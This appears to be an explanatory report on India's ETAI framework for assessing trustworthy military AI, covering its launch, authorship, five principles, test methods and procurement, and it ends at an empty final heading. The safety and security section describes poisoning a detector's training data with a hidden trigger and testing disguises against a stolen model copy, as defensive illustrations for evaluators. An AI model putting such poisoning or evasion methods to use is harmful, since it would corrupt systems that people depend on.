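# India's Evaluating Trustworthy AI (ETAI) framework for the armed forces: principles and structure

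## What the official record says about ETAI

The Evaluating Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ETAI) Framework and Guidelines for the Armed Forces are two companion documents that describe the Indian defence establishment's method for building military artificial intelligence (AI) systems and judging whether they are trustworthy. The ETAI Framework sets out five broad principles and criteria for judging a system against them. The ETAI Guidelines give measures developers can take to meet those criteria. India's Ministry of Defence announced both documents in New Delhi on 17 October 2024.

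The work came out of the Defence Research and Development Organisation (DRDO), the ministry's research and development wing. DRDO designs equipment to requirements set by the army, navy and air force, and its products include the Agni and Prithvi missiles and the Tejas light combat aircraft. Two of its laboratories matter for the history of ETAI. The Scientific Analysis Group (SAG), in Delhi, works on information security and cryptology, the making and breaking of codes. The Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Robotics (CAIR), in Bengaluru, was established in October 1986 and first worked on AI, robotics and control systems, according to DRDO's *Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Robotics (CAIR)*. The Chief of Defence Staff, who took part in the launch, is India's most senior military officer and also heads the Department of Military Affairs, which, according to the Ministry of Defence's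 *Annual Report 2024-25*, promotes joint procurement, training and staffing across the three services.

Nearly everything on the public record about the contents of ETAI comes from a single press release of a few hundred words. The ministry issued it on the day of the launch, and DRDO (2024) reprinted it in a digest of defence news. It covers who spoke, whom they thanked and how the parts of ETAI fit together, but has little useful information on how to carry out an assessment.

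### The launch of 17 October 2024

General Anil Chauhan, the Chief of Defence Staff, launched ETAI with Samir V. Kamat, the Chairman of DRDO. Kamat was also Secretary of the Department of Defence Research and Development, the part of the ministry responsible for designing sensors and weapon systems. The project was therefore publicly backed by both the forces that would use military AI and the government organisation that builds much of it.

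General Chauhan argued that recent conflicts had shown AI to be changing warfare, and that India therefore urgently needed trustworthy systems. He asked that these systems work as intended and withstand attacks from adversaries. A program that recognises vehicles reliably in trials may still fail once an opponent learns which markings confuse it. Trials under expected conditions reveal little about that danger, because an opponent can create conditions that the trials did not include.

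According to the ministry's report of the speech, Kamat said that reliability and robustness were "no longer optional" because without them missions fail and systems have unintended effects. Kamat added that future operations would need AI that was reliable, robust, transparent and safe.

Suma Varughese, the DRDO Director General responsible for microelectronic devices, computational systems and cyber systems, described the ETAI Framework as a risk-based assessment framework that DRDO had developed specifically for defence. In a risk-based assessment, checks are stricter when a failure is more likely or would do more harm, so software that forecasts demand for spare parts would normally face lighter checks than software that proposes targets. Varughese added that the framework's principles, criteria and measures apply equally well to other sectors.

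Those two statements seem slightly at odds, because if the contents suit a hospital or a bank as well as an army, it is not obvious what makes them specific to defence. One possible explanation is that the properties are general but the judgement of risk is military, since it depends on what counts as a serious failure and how hard an enemy will try to cause one. This is an interpretation that the ministry did not offer.

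Varughese also said DRDO would play a key role in implementing the framework and would give all necessary support. The ministry gave no timetable or budget for this work and announced no order requiring the services to use ETAI.

In the ministry's press release, the three speakers gave operational reasons for wanting ETAI, namely that systems should work, resist attack and not cause accidents. Their reported remarks did not mention fairness or privacy, two of ETAI's five principles. A press release is a selective record of a ceremony, however, so the omission does not show that DRDO considers those principles less important.

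Gowri (2026), in a paper on the governance of AI in Indian defence, places ETAI beside the Defence AI Council and the Defence AI Project Agency, which the ministry had already set up to guide and support the adoption of AI across the forces. Unlike these two bodies, ETAI is a method of assessment.

### Who wrote the framework

The official attribution is Chauhan's statement congratulating SAG for developing the ETAI Framework. The ministry named no other laboratory, no individual authors and no outside partners. Read strictly, the statement credits SAG only with the Framework, since the ministry did not separately identify who wrote the Guidelines. SAG probably wrote those too, because the measures in the Guidelines have to fit the Framework's criteria, but this is an inference.

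DRDO's *Cyber, Information & Communication Security* also assigns "Evaluation of Trustworthiness of AI-enabled Systems" to SAG, in a technology foresight table that matches development tasks to laboratories. The task is one of seven listed under security evaluation, all assigned to SAG. The others include security analysis of blockchain networks, tools for network security assurance, and the evaluation of smart devices on public networks. The table is undated, so it does not show whether SAG was given the task before or after it wrote ETAI.

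Official sources give no basis for calling CAIR ETAI's author or co-author, though CAIR's work is close to ETAI's subject. DRDO lists among CAIR's duties applied research to adapt AI for military use, with attention to dependability and to security against adversaries, and the delivery of finished systems to users. But DRDO's published descriptions of CAIR do not mention ETAI, and CAIR's tasks in the foresight table concern security chips, encryption between network nodes, and cryptography meant to withstand quantum computers. CAIR's scientists may have advised SAG or commented on drafts, but no official source records that they did.

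The credit to SAG matters because security laboratories test products differently from developers. DRDO's *Scientific Analysis Group (SAG)* describes the laboratory's mission as developing tools for analysing security and information technology products, and running facilities for electronic probing and for the analysis of signals and protocols. People who do this work assume an intelligent opponent. Developers typically measure how often a system is right on a sample of ordinary cases, whereas security evaluators look for the one case that an attacker would choose. Chauhan's insistence on resistance to attack fits this approach, and it seems reasonable to expect that the unpublished criteria cover adversarial attack, meaning any deliberate attempt to make an AI system fail, in some depth.

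The same background gives some reason to doubt other parts of ETAI, because a laboratory that works on codes and networks gets little practice with fairness, or with how an officer under time pressure will read a machine's recommendation. SAG may have brought in specialists on such questions, but the ministry did not mention any. DRDO (2024) reported in its December newsletter that SAG had signed a five-year agreement with the National Institute of Technology in Delhi on 26 November 2024, too late to have shaped the launch text. The agreement provides for joint research and training in subjects that include AI and machine learning, network security, cryptology and cloud computing.

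CAIR delivers AI systems to military users, so it would have an incentive to set easy tests for them. Giving that job to SAG avoids the most direct form of this conflict of interest, but the separation is limited. DRDO's *Micro Electronic Devices, Computational Systems & Cyber Security (MCC)* shows that SAG and CAIR belong to the same cluster of laboratories under one Director General, a post Varughese held at the launch. If SAG were to evaluate CAIR's systems under ETAI, the evaluator and the developer would report to the same superior. The cluster also includes a young scientists' laboratory devoted to AI, and SAG develops some AI of its own, including tools to automate cyber defence and security assessment.

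### Principles, criteria and measures

ETAI has three levels. The top level consists of five principles: Reliability and Robustness, Safety and Security, Transparency, Fairness, and Privacy. Each is too broad to test directly. For example, an engineer must decide what counts as enough transparency before testing for it.

A criterion turns a principle into a condition that a particular system either meets or does not meet, or perhaps meets to some degree. The Framework contains the principles and criteria. The Guidelines contain the third level, measures, which are steps that people take while building and running a system so that it satisfies the criteria. The last column of the table follows an invented example, a program that finds vehicles in drone pictures. Only the name of the principle in that column comes from ETAI.

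| Level | Document | Function | Invented example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principle | Framework | Names a broad property | Reliability and Robustness |
| Criterion | Framework | States a condition for judging the property | The program still finds most vehicles in terrain that was absent from its training pictures |
| Measure | Guidelines | Gives a step towards meeting the condition | Developers keep back all pictures from one region and test the program on them |

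The ministry referred to the "AI pipeline" when it described the measures. The phrase usually means the whole sequence of making and running an AI system, from requirements and data through training and testing to deployment and monitoring. A developer who first reads the Guidelines when the product is finished may be too late to take some of the measures. In the invented example, once the developers have trained the program on every picture they own, they have no unseen region left to test it on.

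The ministry named two kinds of user, developers and evaluators, who would use ETAI to build and assess trustworthy AI. It did not assign the Guidelines to developers and the Framework to evaluators, and each group plausibly needs both. A developer has to know the criterion to understand what a measure is for. An evaluator may want proof that the developer took the measure, but must also check whether the system meets the criterion, since a team can run the right test and get a bad result. The ministry did not name commanders and operators, who would rely on the finished systems, as users.

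Official descriptions differ slightly on where the measures belong. Varughese spoke of the principles, criteria and measures of the Framework, as though it contained all three, while the ministry's closing description assigns the measures to the Guidelines. Most likely, "the framework" is sometimes shorthand for the whole package. The ministry's fuller description is the better guide to the structure.

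### What DRDO and the ministry have not published

Neither document appears to be public in full. DRDO's monthly newsletter would have been a natural place for the text or a summary, but the November and December 2024 issues contain neither and do not report the launch. Timing cannot explain the omission, because both issues cover later events. The November cover story is about an industry workshop held in New Delhi on 18 October, the day after the ETAI ceremony (DRDO, 2024), and the December issue covers a technology management conference that Chauhan opened on 24 October.

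Other early accounts do not supply the missing information. The Week's *Defence ops to get smarter* (2024) repeated the ministry's statement on the day it was released. IndiaAI, the government's AI portal, gave the same content, credited the ministry's release and did not link to a full text. MP-IDSA's *Defence Newsletter* (2024), from a defence think tank in New Delhi, covered the launch in one sentence and linked to the release. All three carry the ministry's own account, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

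The missing material includes most of what an evaluator would need:

- The ministry called the set of criteria "comprehensive" but did not give their number or wording, or how they divide among the five principles.
- It is unknown whether an assessment ends in a score, a pass or fail, or a written judgement. If there are thresholds, none is public, nor is any rule on whether strength under one principle can make up for weakness under another.
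- Varughese's description implies that riskier systems face stricter assessment. How many risk classes exist, what puts a system in one of them and who decides are all unpublished, and ETAI may grade risk without fixed classes.
- The measures themselves are unpublished, as is any indication of which are compulsory and which are advice.
- The ministry did not identify the evaluators. They could be SAG's own staff, officers of the services or an outside body, and nothing public establishes what happens to a system that they find wanting.

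DRDO may well circulate the full text among its laboratories, the services and their contractors. At the launch, the ministry did not say whether the documents are classified, restricted to official users, or available to anyone who asks.

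## What the five principles ask of an AI system, and how each can be tested

ETAI's criteria are unpublished, but other bodies' definitions and tests for the same properties give an idea of what an assessment could involve. The closest military counterpart is *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025), from the European Defence Agency's TAID Working Group. An annex defines more than forty properties and suggests a way to measure most of them.

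The European list matches ETAI's principles only loosely. It has entries for reliability, robustness and transparency, but none named fairness or privacy; the closest are bias and confidentiality. Safety is a heading with five entries, and the group gave no measurement for any of them. Matching the two lists therefore takes judgement, and the tests below are not ETAI's own.

A list of properties also does not explain how to test for them. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) makes this point about the European Union's AI Act and the American government's voluntary risk framework, which set expectations for robustness without specifying how to audit it. An evaluator still has to choose the data, the attacks and the pass mark.

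### Reliability and robustness

A reliable system gives correct results consistently in the conditions its developers planned for, and a robust one keeps performing when those conditions change or someone interferes. The two overlap. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC treat robustness as part of reliability in their joint quality model for AI, and ETAI puts both in one principle.

The TAID Working Group defines robustness as maintaining the intended performance "under any circumstances". Nobody can test this because the possible circumstances are endless. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025), a study of the robustness requirement in EU law, offers testers a more useful approach by separating the robustness *of what* from the robustness *to what*. Specifying both gives a testable claim, such as "the share of vehicles found stays above 90% when snow covers the ground".

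The military needs to guard against a system that passes its trials and then fails at the front, where the season, the terrain or the enemy's camouflage differs from the training data. To test reliability, the TAID Working Group recommends checking five cases, taken from an article by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The table uses invented results to show how these cases apply to the previous section's program for finding vehicles in drone pictures.

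| Case | Test | Invented result |
|---|---|---|
| Data like the training data | New pictures of plains | Finds 96% of vehicles |
| Similar data with some variation | Pictures of the same vehicles in snow | Finds 78% |
| Unfamiliar data | Thermal images, which were absent from training | Flags 35% of them as unfamiliar |
| Calibration of confidence | Detections reported with 90% confidence | 70% are correct |
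| Altered inputs | Vehicles painted to confuse the program | Finds 41% |

Combining these results into one score would hide the problem. If nine-tenths of the vehicles in a test set are on plains and one-tenth are in snow, the program finds 94.2% of them overall. In a snowbound sector, the program would still miss more than one vehicle in five. Developers could respond by training it on more winter pictures or restricting its use to snow-free ground.

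The result for unfamiliar data measures whether the program can detect data it was not built to handle. The TAID Working Group describes a check that estimates how likely a set of data is to come from the conditions the system was built for. The estimate should be high for suitable data and low for everything else. A program with a good check could pass unfamiliar images to a human analyst, but the invented detector would process 65% of the thermal images as if they were suitable.

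Calibration matters because officers may act on the confidence figure. Here, detections given 90% confidence are correct only 70% of the time, so a commander willing to accept one mistaken detection in ten would get three. To measure calibration, testers group detections by stated confidence and compare each group's average confidence with the share that were correct.

The choice of score can mislead too. Suppose testers cut their pictures into 10,000 tiles, of which 100 contain a vehicle. The program finds 96 of the 100 and raises 384 false alarms. It has classified 96% of all tiles correctly, yet four out of five of its alarms are false. For unbalanced data of this sort the TAID Working Group prefers the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct (precision, here 20%) with the share of vehicles found (recall, here 96%):

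F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.33

The 41% under attack means little until the testers describe the attacker. Painting a pattern on a truck roof is much harder than changing individual pixels in a digital file, and a program may withstand one attack and fail under the other. *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) lists several resources for such tests, including ISO/IEC 24029-2, a method for evaluating the robustness of neural networks; IEEE 3129-2023, a set of test procedures for image recognition; and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, free software with more than eighty methods of attack and defence.

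Opinions differ on how much the standards help. GuardAI's *Review of EU and international standards* (2026) selected both published parts of ISO/IEC 24029 from an initial 886 standards for close analysis, because it judged them directly applicable to neural networks in safety-critical systems. *Lost in Vagueness* calls the first part highly generic, little more than an overview of methods. Both can be right, since a relevant standard can still leave the evaluator to decide how much snow or how strong an attack a military detector must withstand.

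### What a clean test record proves

Some errors are so serious that testers hope to see none. Suppose evaluators want to know how often the hypothetical detector labels a marked ambulance as a military truck. They show it 300 randomly chosen pictures of ambulances, and it never makes this mistake.

If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

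(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. With 300 trials the bound is about 1%, so a detector with a clean record could still mislabel nearly one ambulance in a hundred. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 clean trials.

The bound also holds only if the trials are independent and drawn from the conditions of use. Three hundred frames from one flight over one ambulance are closer to a single trial than to 300. If all the pictures were taken in the plains, the result puts no limit on the failure rate in snow, where the ambulance's markings may be hard to see.

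The assumption of random sampling does not hold against an adversary. Suppose the true failure rate is 0.5%, which is within the bound, and an adversary with a copy of the detector tries 1,000 random variations of a disguise. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99%, and the adversary can then use that disguise every time.

### Safety and security

Safety concerns unintended harm, and security concerns deliberate harm. A driverless supply truck is unsafe if it brakes late in a dust storm, and insecure if it brakes late because an enemy has tampered with its software. The damage may look the same, but the tests differ because an attacker, unlike an accident, can adapt to a defence.

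The main difficulty in testing for accidents is that nobody can test every situation. The TAID Working Group describes a method called criticality analysis for reducing the number. Engineers first identify factors that make a situation dangerous, such as dust. They then propose a cause and check it against data. For example, dust might scatter the beam of the truck's laser sensor, so that it detects the vehicle ahead too late. If the evidence supports this, they can group the many situations that share this cause and test a manageable selection of dust levels and speeds. The method can still miss a danger that no expert thought of.

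The harm an error does also depends on what the system may do without a human. The TAID Working Group lists five levels of autonomy for weapons. At level two a program suggests targets and a human chooses among them, while at level five it selects and attacks targets without further human involvement. If the program mistakes a civilian bus for a target, a human can reject the suggestion at level two, but at level five the program attacks the bus. The group also lists governability, a NATO principle that covers the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Testers can check this by causing a fault and timing the shutdown. ETAI has no separate principle on human control, though its safety criteria may cover it.

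Security tests have to cover the different points at which an enemy can interfere. An enemy can alter the inputs to a finished system in use, as with the painted trucks above, or poison the data earlier, during training. Suppose someone slips a few hundred pictures into the training set that show trucks with an orange square on the roof but are labeled "empty ground". The finished detector could work normally on ordinary pictures but miss any truck with an orange square. A standard accuracy test would not reveal this, because its pictures contain no orange squares.

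To protect data integrity, the TAID Working Group suggests, among other measures, computing a hash of the trained model, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and recomputing it before each use. This would catch an enemy who swaps the model after training, but not the orange squares, because the developers would have hashed a model that was already poisoned. A log of where each piece of data came from is more useful against poisoning. Evaluators could test these safeguards by planting harmless poisoned data and seeing whether the developers notice.

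An enemy that steals a model can test disguises on its own copy in private, as in the ambulance calculation. The TAID Working Group includes preventing disclosure and reverse engineering in what it calls AI self-protection, but it proposes no way to measure this property. A friendly team could test it by querying the system from outside and counting how many queries they need to build a close imitation.

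Civilian standards bodies have gone further here. According to TelecomTV's *ETSI issues standard for AI model security*, the European telecommunications standards body ETSI has issued baseline cybersecurity requirements for AI systems, including generative ones. According to Fraunhofer FOKUS's *ETSI publishes technical report on testing AI and ML systems*, an earlier ETSI report on testing machine learning provides metrics for security, correctness, robustness and freedom from bias.

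### Transparency

The TAID Working Group defines transparency as giving stakeholders appropriate information about a system, such as its goals, known limitations, training methods and data. This guards against misplaced trust. For example, an officer who does not know that the detector was trained without images of snow may assume a valley is empty in winter because the detector found nothing there.

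Documentation is most useful before a mission because it describes the conditions in which the system works. Testers can give it to operators and ask them to sort a set of planned missions into suitable and unsuitable ones. If the operators sort them badly, the documentation is inadequate, even if it looks complete.

Traceability, the ability to follow data and events through a system's life, matters mostly after a decision has been made. People investigating a mistaken strike would need to know which version of the model was running, what image it received and what the operator saw. A practical test is to choose a past decision at random and ask a team to reconstruct it from the logs alone.

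An explanation can help while the operator is deciding. For image recognition, the explanation is often a saliency map, which highlights the parts of a picture that most influenced the result. If the highlight falls on tyre tracks rather than the supposed truck, the operator has reason to doubt the detection. But a plausible map can misrepresent how the program reached its answer. Testers can check the map by covering the highlighted area and running the program again. If the answer barely changes, the map was probably misleading.

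The European guidance is weak on how to score transparency. The TAID Working Group suggests a score with five factors, including documentation and model interpretability, and cites a company's blog post as its source. It gives no weights for the factors, so a system with extensive documentation but useless explanations could score well or badly, depending on how the evaluator weights them.

### Fairness

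Fairness is a serious concern when a military AI system classifies people. International humanitarian law requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, and a program that does this less accurately for one population exposes that population to more danger.

Another hypothetical system labels people in drone video as armed or unarmed. It wrongly labels 2% of unarmed people as armed in region A and 8% in region B, where many farmers carry long tools. If 1,000 unarmed people are filmed in each region, the system mislabels 20 in A and 80 in B. The combined error rate of 5% overstates the error in A and understates it in B.

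The TAID Working Group defines bias as a systematic difference in the treatment of "certain objects, people or groups", so the term would also cover a detector that misses one make of truck more often than others. The group's only advice on measuring bias is to use a statistical approach, while India's civil authorities have published much more detail.

The Telecommunication Engineering Centre (TEC), the standards body of India's telecommunications department, issued standard TEC 57050:2023 for assessing and rating the fairness of AI systems. OpenGov Asia reported that TEC drew on consultations with stakeholders and experts. *Enhancements for Developing a Comprehensive AI Fairness Assessment Standard* (Agarwal, Kumar and Nene, 2025) describes the standard's three steps: assessors use a questionnaire to classify the risk of bias, choose metrics and thresholds that suit the use, and test the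 system in various scenarios.

The choice of metric in the second step matters a great deal. Prakash, Prasad and Agarwal (2026), in *Nishpaksh*, a paper on a software tool for applying the TEC standard, give formulas for several:

- Statistical parity difference is the gap between groups in the share of people who receive a given label. It would be a poor choice for the armed-person program, because if more people in region A really are armed, an accurate program should label more of them so.
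- Average odds difference is the mean of two gaps, one in the false positive rate and one in the true positive rate (the share of armed people correctly labelled). Suppose the program finds 96% of armed people in region A and 90% in region B. The gaps are then −6 and +6 percentage points, and they average to zero.
- Equalized odds adds the sizes of the same two gaps without their signs, which gives 12 points and exposes the problem.

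The standard then combines the metrics for each attribute, such as sex or race, into a Bias Index, and combines these indices into an overall Fairness Score, where 1 is best. The Bias Index is the root-mean-square distance between a system's metrics and a set of reference values. Agarwal and colleagues describe the reference values as the ideal ones, so the reference for a gap between groups would be zero. Prakash and colleagues instead used the results of a baseline model they had trained to be fair.

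That change can reverse which model scores as fairer. Prakash and colleagues tested three models that predict whether American criminal defendants will reoffend. They report that the baseline came closest to parity, but in their results table the model they call racially biased has smaller gaps than the baseline on all five metrics. The table's figures give a Bias Index of about 0.38 for the baseline and 0.18 for the "biased" model when measured from zero, but 0 and 0.20 when measured from the baseline. A defence evaluator who adopted a single fairness score would need to set the reference values first.

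The TEC standard could not assess either of the invented military systems as it stands, because it covers tabular data, not images. Agarwal and colleagues propose extending it to images, for instance by checking whether groups appear in comparable lighting and from comparable angles, and by testing a model on images from a different source. One of the three researchers works at the Defence Institute of Advanced Technology, under the Ministry of Defence. This links the civil standard to the defence establishment, but it is not evidence that ETAI's criteria draw on the standard.

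According to Agarwal and Nene, TEC was also developing a similar standard in 2025 for the robustness of AI in telecom networks and digital infrastructure. They treat the fairness standard as a model for standards on other aspects of AI.

Small groups remain a problem under any standard. If a test includes only 30 people from a minority and the program makes no mistakes on them, its error rate for that minority could still be as high as about 10% under the 3/n rule. Prakash and colleagues' tool reports 95% confidence intervals, which would at least make this uncertainty visible.

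### Privacy

A trained model can retain parts of its training data. Suppose an army trains a language model on patrol reports and staff records. A user who types the opening words of a report might get back a real grid reference or a soldier's medical history. Anyone who captures a device with the model on it could do the same without time pressure.

Privacy usually refers to information about people. The nearest European property, confidentiality, covers any information that unauthorised people should not see, including military secrets. It is unknown whether ETAI's privacy principle also covers classified data that concerns no individual, but the same tests work for both kinds of data.

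Testers can plant invented records, such as a false radio callsign with a random number, in the training data and then try to make the finished model reproduce the number. Because the number exists nowhere else, success would show that the model memorised it. Another test checks whether an outsider can tell which records the developers trained the model on. The tester takes 1,000 records from the training data and 1,000 similar ones that were left out, and guesses which are which from the model's responses. Random guessing would be right about half the time, so a success rate of 70% would indicate a leak.

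Here too, the average can hide the worst cases. A model might protect most records but reproduce a few unusual ones word for word, and those may be the most sensitive. Removing names does not solve this, because a patrol's route and timing can identify the unit.

### Where the principles conflict

The five principles can't be evaluated as separate checklists, because some improvements under one make another worse. The clearest example is the conflict between transparency and secrecy, which appears in the European list. Under transparency, the TAID Working Group recommends disclosing a system's architecture, algorithms and data sources. Under AI self-protection, it wants the system to prevent disclosure and reverse engineering. Neither entry includes a rule for deciding between them.

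The word "appropriate" in the group's definition of transparency suggests a partial solution, giving different people different information. An operator needs to know that the detector fails in snow but doesn't need the training pictures, while an evaluator needs nearly everything. However, restricting information means fewer people can spot a mistake. Explanations are also hard to confine to one audience, because a saliency map that helps an operator catch an error would also show an enemy with a captured terminal which features to disguise.

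Robustness can conflict with accuracy because the most informative clues in ordinary data may be the easiest to fake. Suppose a detector can identify a truck either by its overall shape, which is right 90% of the time and hard to alter, or by a majority vote of nine surface-texture details, each independently right 75% of the time. The vote is right about 95% of the time, so developers who look only at ordinary accuracy will choose texture. But an enemy who repaints the truck to reverse every texture clue cuts that detector's accuracy to about 5%, while the shape detector stays at 90%.

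With these numbers, texture is the better choice if the enemy has repainted fewer than about 6% of the objects, and shape is better above that. Better training data might remove the conflict by making shape the more accurate clue as well. Where the conflict remains, the evaluator needs both the test results and an estimate of how often the enemy will attack to settle it.

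## How an assessment could fit between design and induction

The launch statement that DRDO reprinted contains only two facts relevant to how and when an assessment takes place: the Framework is risk-based, and the measures in the Guidelines apply in the AI pipeline. The ministry did not describe the steps between a system's first design and its induction (the formal acceptance of equipment or software into service). The sequence below is reconstructed from engineering practice and European guidance, and its examples are invented.

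### How a risk-based assessment works

In a common method, assessors list the ways a system could cause harm, rate how likely and how severe each one is, decide how much evidence of safety they need, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. ETAI may or may not follow these steps.

The TAID Working Group also wrote a *Risk Assessment Guideline* (2025), which helps mainly with the first step. It covers eighteen risks that arise in engineering, development, deployment and the organisation around the system. For each, the group describes the likely damage, the properties to measure and some ways to reduce the risk. The group mentions likelihood and severity only once, when it says that guidelines and regulations should use them, along with the system's autonomy, to define risk levels. The guideline has no rating scale, so assessors would have to supply their own.

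The table applies the four steps to two programs. A maintenance predictor analyses vibrations from helicopter gearboxes and warns mechanics when one is wearing out. A targeting aid marks vehicles in drone video as possible targets, and an officer decides what to do about them.

| Step | Maintenance predictor | Targeting aid |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Misses a worn gearbox | Marks an ambulance as a target |
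| Likelihood | Moderate, because sensors work loose | Low in clear weather, higher in dust |
| Severity | Low, because mechanics still inspect every gearbox on a fixed schedule | Very high, because people may die |
| Evidence required | Miss rate below 5%: about 60 worn gearboxes without a miss | Error rate below 0.1%: about 3,000 ambulances without an error |
| Remaining risk | A late repair, which an engineering officer can accept | A mistaken strike, which a senior commander must consider with legal advice |

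The numbers of trials come from the previous section's 3/n rule. Under the stricter assessment, the targeting aid needs fifty times as many clean trials.

The severity depends on how people use the program. If the air force came to trust the predictor and stopped the scheduled inspections, a failing gearbox that the predictor missed could bring down a helicopter. The original 60 trials would then no longer be enough, even though the software was the same. A risk rating should therefore apply to a particular use, and assessors should revisit it when that use changes.

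The last step is easy to get wrong when two safeguards share a weakness. Suppose the targeting aid is shown ambulances 20,000 times and wrongly marks 20 of them. An officer who catches nine errors in ten would leave two. But the officer is looking at the same dusty images that caused the program's errors, so might catch only half and leave ten.

### From requirements to field trials

Some failures begin before anyone collects data. The TAID Working Group warns that developers may test on the wrong data because nobody properly defined the conditions of use, or choose an unsuitable model because the requirements were wrong. Goussac and Boulanin (2026), in *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, a report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), call for "explicit, testable and contractable requirements" before a ministry invites bids. For the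 predictor, developers might record that it must warn mechanics at least 20 flying hours before a failure in 95% of cases, with at most one false alarm per 500 flying hours. An evaluator would check that each requirement can be tested in a way the program could fail. Goussac and Boulanin also want buyers to ask whether a method without AI would work, such as replacing every gearbox after a fixed number of hours.

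When collecting data, developers would record which helicopter each sample came from, where the sensor was, what the weather was like and who labelled the gearbox as worn. The TAID Working Group lists differences in climate, differences in sensor position and poor labelling among the causes of bad performance in the field. An evaluator would also look for leakage, where information from the test data gets into the training data. Suppose the developers have recordings from 40 helicopters and divide them at random into training and test sets. The predictor scores 97%, partly because it has learned what each helicopter sounds like. The evaluator divides the recordings again so that no helicopter is in both sets, the developers retrain the predictor, and the score falls to 81%, which is a better guide to how it will do on a new helicopter.

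Rare failures need separate treatment because the developers may have few real examples, perhaps only six of a gearbox cracking suddenly. The TAID Working Group recommends filling such gaps with synthetic data. An evaluator would probably want the developers to train the program on simulated cracks and keep the real ones for testing, since a program trained only on simulated cracks may have learned the quirks of the simulator.

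During training, developers would record the versions of the data and code, the settings and every model they tried, including the ones they rejected. The number of rejected models matters because choosing the best of many inflates its score. Suppose the developers train 20 models that are each right 90% of the time and test them all on the same number of recordings, 200. If their errors are independent, the best will score about 94% by luck alone. An evaluator can correct for this by testing the chosen model on recordings the developers have never seen. The evaluator could also try to rebuild the model from the records.

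Most of the tests described in the previous section would come next, and the evaluator would mainly check that the metrics suit the system's use. The TAID Working Group notes that an error in one frame may do no harm when a program examines a video, but an error can produce a wrong result when the program gets only a single picture. The group adds that loose metrics can make a system unsafe, while overly strict ones can make it inefficient. Goussac and Boulanin note that formal methods, which verify a system's behaviour mathematically, are hard to apply to machine learning. Evaluators therefore rely on simulations and operational tests, which show only part of how a system behaves.

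Field trials add real equipment and real users. The TAID Working Group warns that faulty hardware or networks can repeat, delay or corrupt data, so an evaluator might unplug a vibration sensor in flight and see whether the predictor reports a fault or a healthy gearbox. The group also warns that people lose skills when they rely on AI, and recommends continuous training with and without the system. It suggests transparency as the metric for this risk, which is a poor choice because mechanics can lose their skills even when the predictor is fully documented. An evaluator could test for this directly by switching the predictor off and having mechanics diagnose a set of gearboxes.

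### Acceptance, monitoring and retraining

At acceptance, someone with authority compares the evidence with the requirements and could then approve the system, restrict its use, send it back or reject it. A useful record would identify the exact version of the model, which is needed to prove later that the software in a helicopter, for example, is the software that passed. It would also state the conditions in which the model may operate, the remaining risks and who accepted them.

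The assessment at acceptance cannot be final because conditions change. The TAID Working Group uses the term "data drift" for cases where inputs gradually come to differ from those in training and performance declines. A new gearbox oil, for example, might change the vibrations enough to hide signs of wear. To detect drift, the group recommends monitoring the model in service. Developers would log each warning and what the mechanics found, and an evaluator would compare the results with those at acceptance.

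However, if mechanics open only the gearboxes that the predictor flags, that log will record its false alarms but not its misses until something breaks. To find misses sooner, they would also need to open a random sample of the gearboxes that the predictor doesn't flag.

The usual response to drift is to retrain the model on new data. A retrained model needs a fresh assessment because training can change its behaviour on any input, including those it used to handle well. Suppose the old predictor is right on 900 of 1,000 test recordings and the new one on 930. The new one might have corrected 70 errors and introduced 40. If all 40 come from helicopters based in the desert, the new predictor is worse for the crews there, even though its overall score is higher. An evaluator would therefore need to compare the two versions recording by recording. The new data could also contain errors or deliberate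 poisoning, and some of the old test recordings may have ended up in the new training set.

According to the TAID Working Group, retraining can sometimes happen in the machine itself, but it should account for the lack of supervision and limited computing power. Otherwise, a central station can collect the data and send out an updated model. Central retraining looks much easier to assess, because if 40 helicopters each retrained their own predictor, the air force would soon have 40 different models, none of which had passed an evaluation.

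A fresh assessment need not repeat all the earlier work. The requirements may still hold, and evaluators may be able to reuse results from trials of unchanged hardware. But if developers retrain the model every month and an assessment takes three months, the approved version will always be out of date. One compromise would be to agree in advance on quick tests for small updates and require a full assessment when the use, the type of data or the design of the model changes. This would suit the maintenance predictor better than the targeting aid, where a single new error could kill people.

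Legal reviews of weapons raise a similar problem. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states that have joined the Protocol to review whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would break international law. Goussac and Boulanin point out that the Protocol does not define "new", so it is unclear when an AI capability that changes repeatedly needs another review. India is not a party to the Protocol.

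### Turning principles into contract terms

An assessment achieves little if the supplier has no duty to cooperate with the evaluators or fix the problems they find. Goussac and Boulanin argue that the contract is a critical opportunity because it determines what the supplier must deliver and prove, and who is accountable for failures. They want published expectations that turn principles into acceptable error rates, confidence thresholds, documentation requirements and testing protocols.

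For the targeting aid, a reliability term could set a maximum error rate for each type of terrain, which the army would measure on its own images. A transparency term could require the supplier to describe the training data and its known gaps before trials begin. Another term could require the supplier to give notice of every update and let the army keep the old version until the new one passes testing. Payment could depend on the test results.

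The buyer also needs the means to check suppliers' claims. Goussac and Boulanin insist that states cannot simply accept suppliers' assurances, and suggest that states develop their own expertise or use trusted outside evaluators. As partial examples, they cite an American defence plan for responsible AI, which calls for standard contract language on independent testing and performance monitoring, and Britain's AI Model Arena, which evaluates models against defence benchmarks.

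It is uncertain how well such terms work. Goussac and Boulanin studied efforts to speed up procurement in Ukraine, the United States and Britain, and found it difficult to establish how states were carrying out their commitments to responsible AI. Their report leaves out logistics and other support functions because most of them do not raise the same concerns under international law. The report therefore applies more clearly to the targeting aid than to the maintenance predictor.

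The advice to publish expectations points to a practical problem with ETAI, because a company cannot design a product to meet criteria it has not seen. DRDO could solve this for existing contractors by giving them the documents privately, but a start-up deciding whether to enter the market would still have to guess the criteria.

### Whether Indian procurement rules require ETAI

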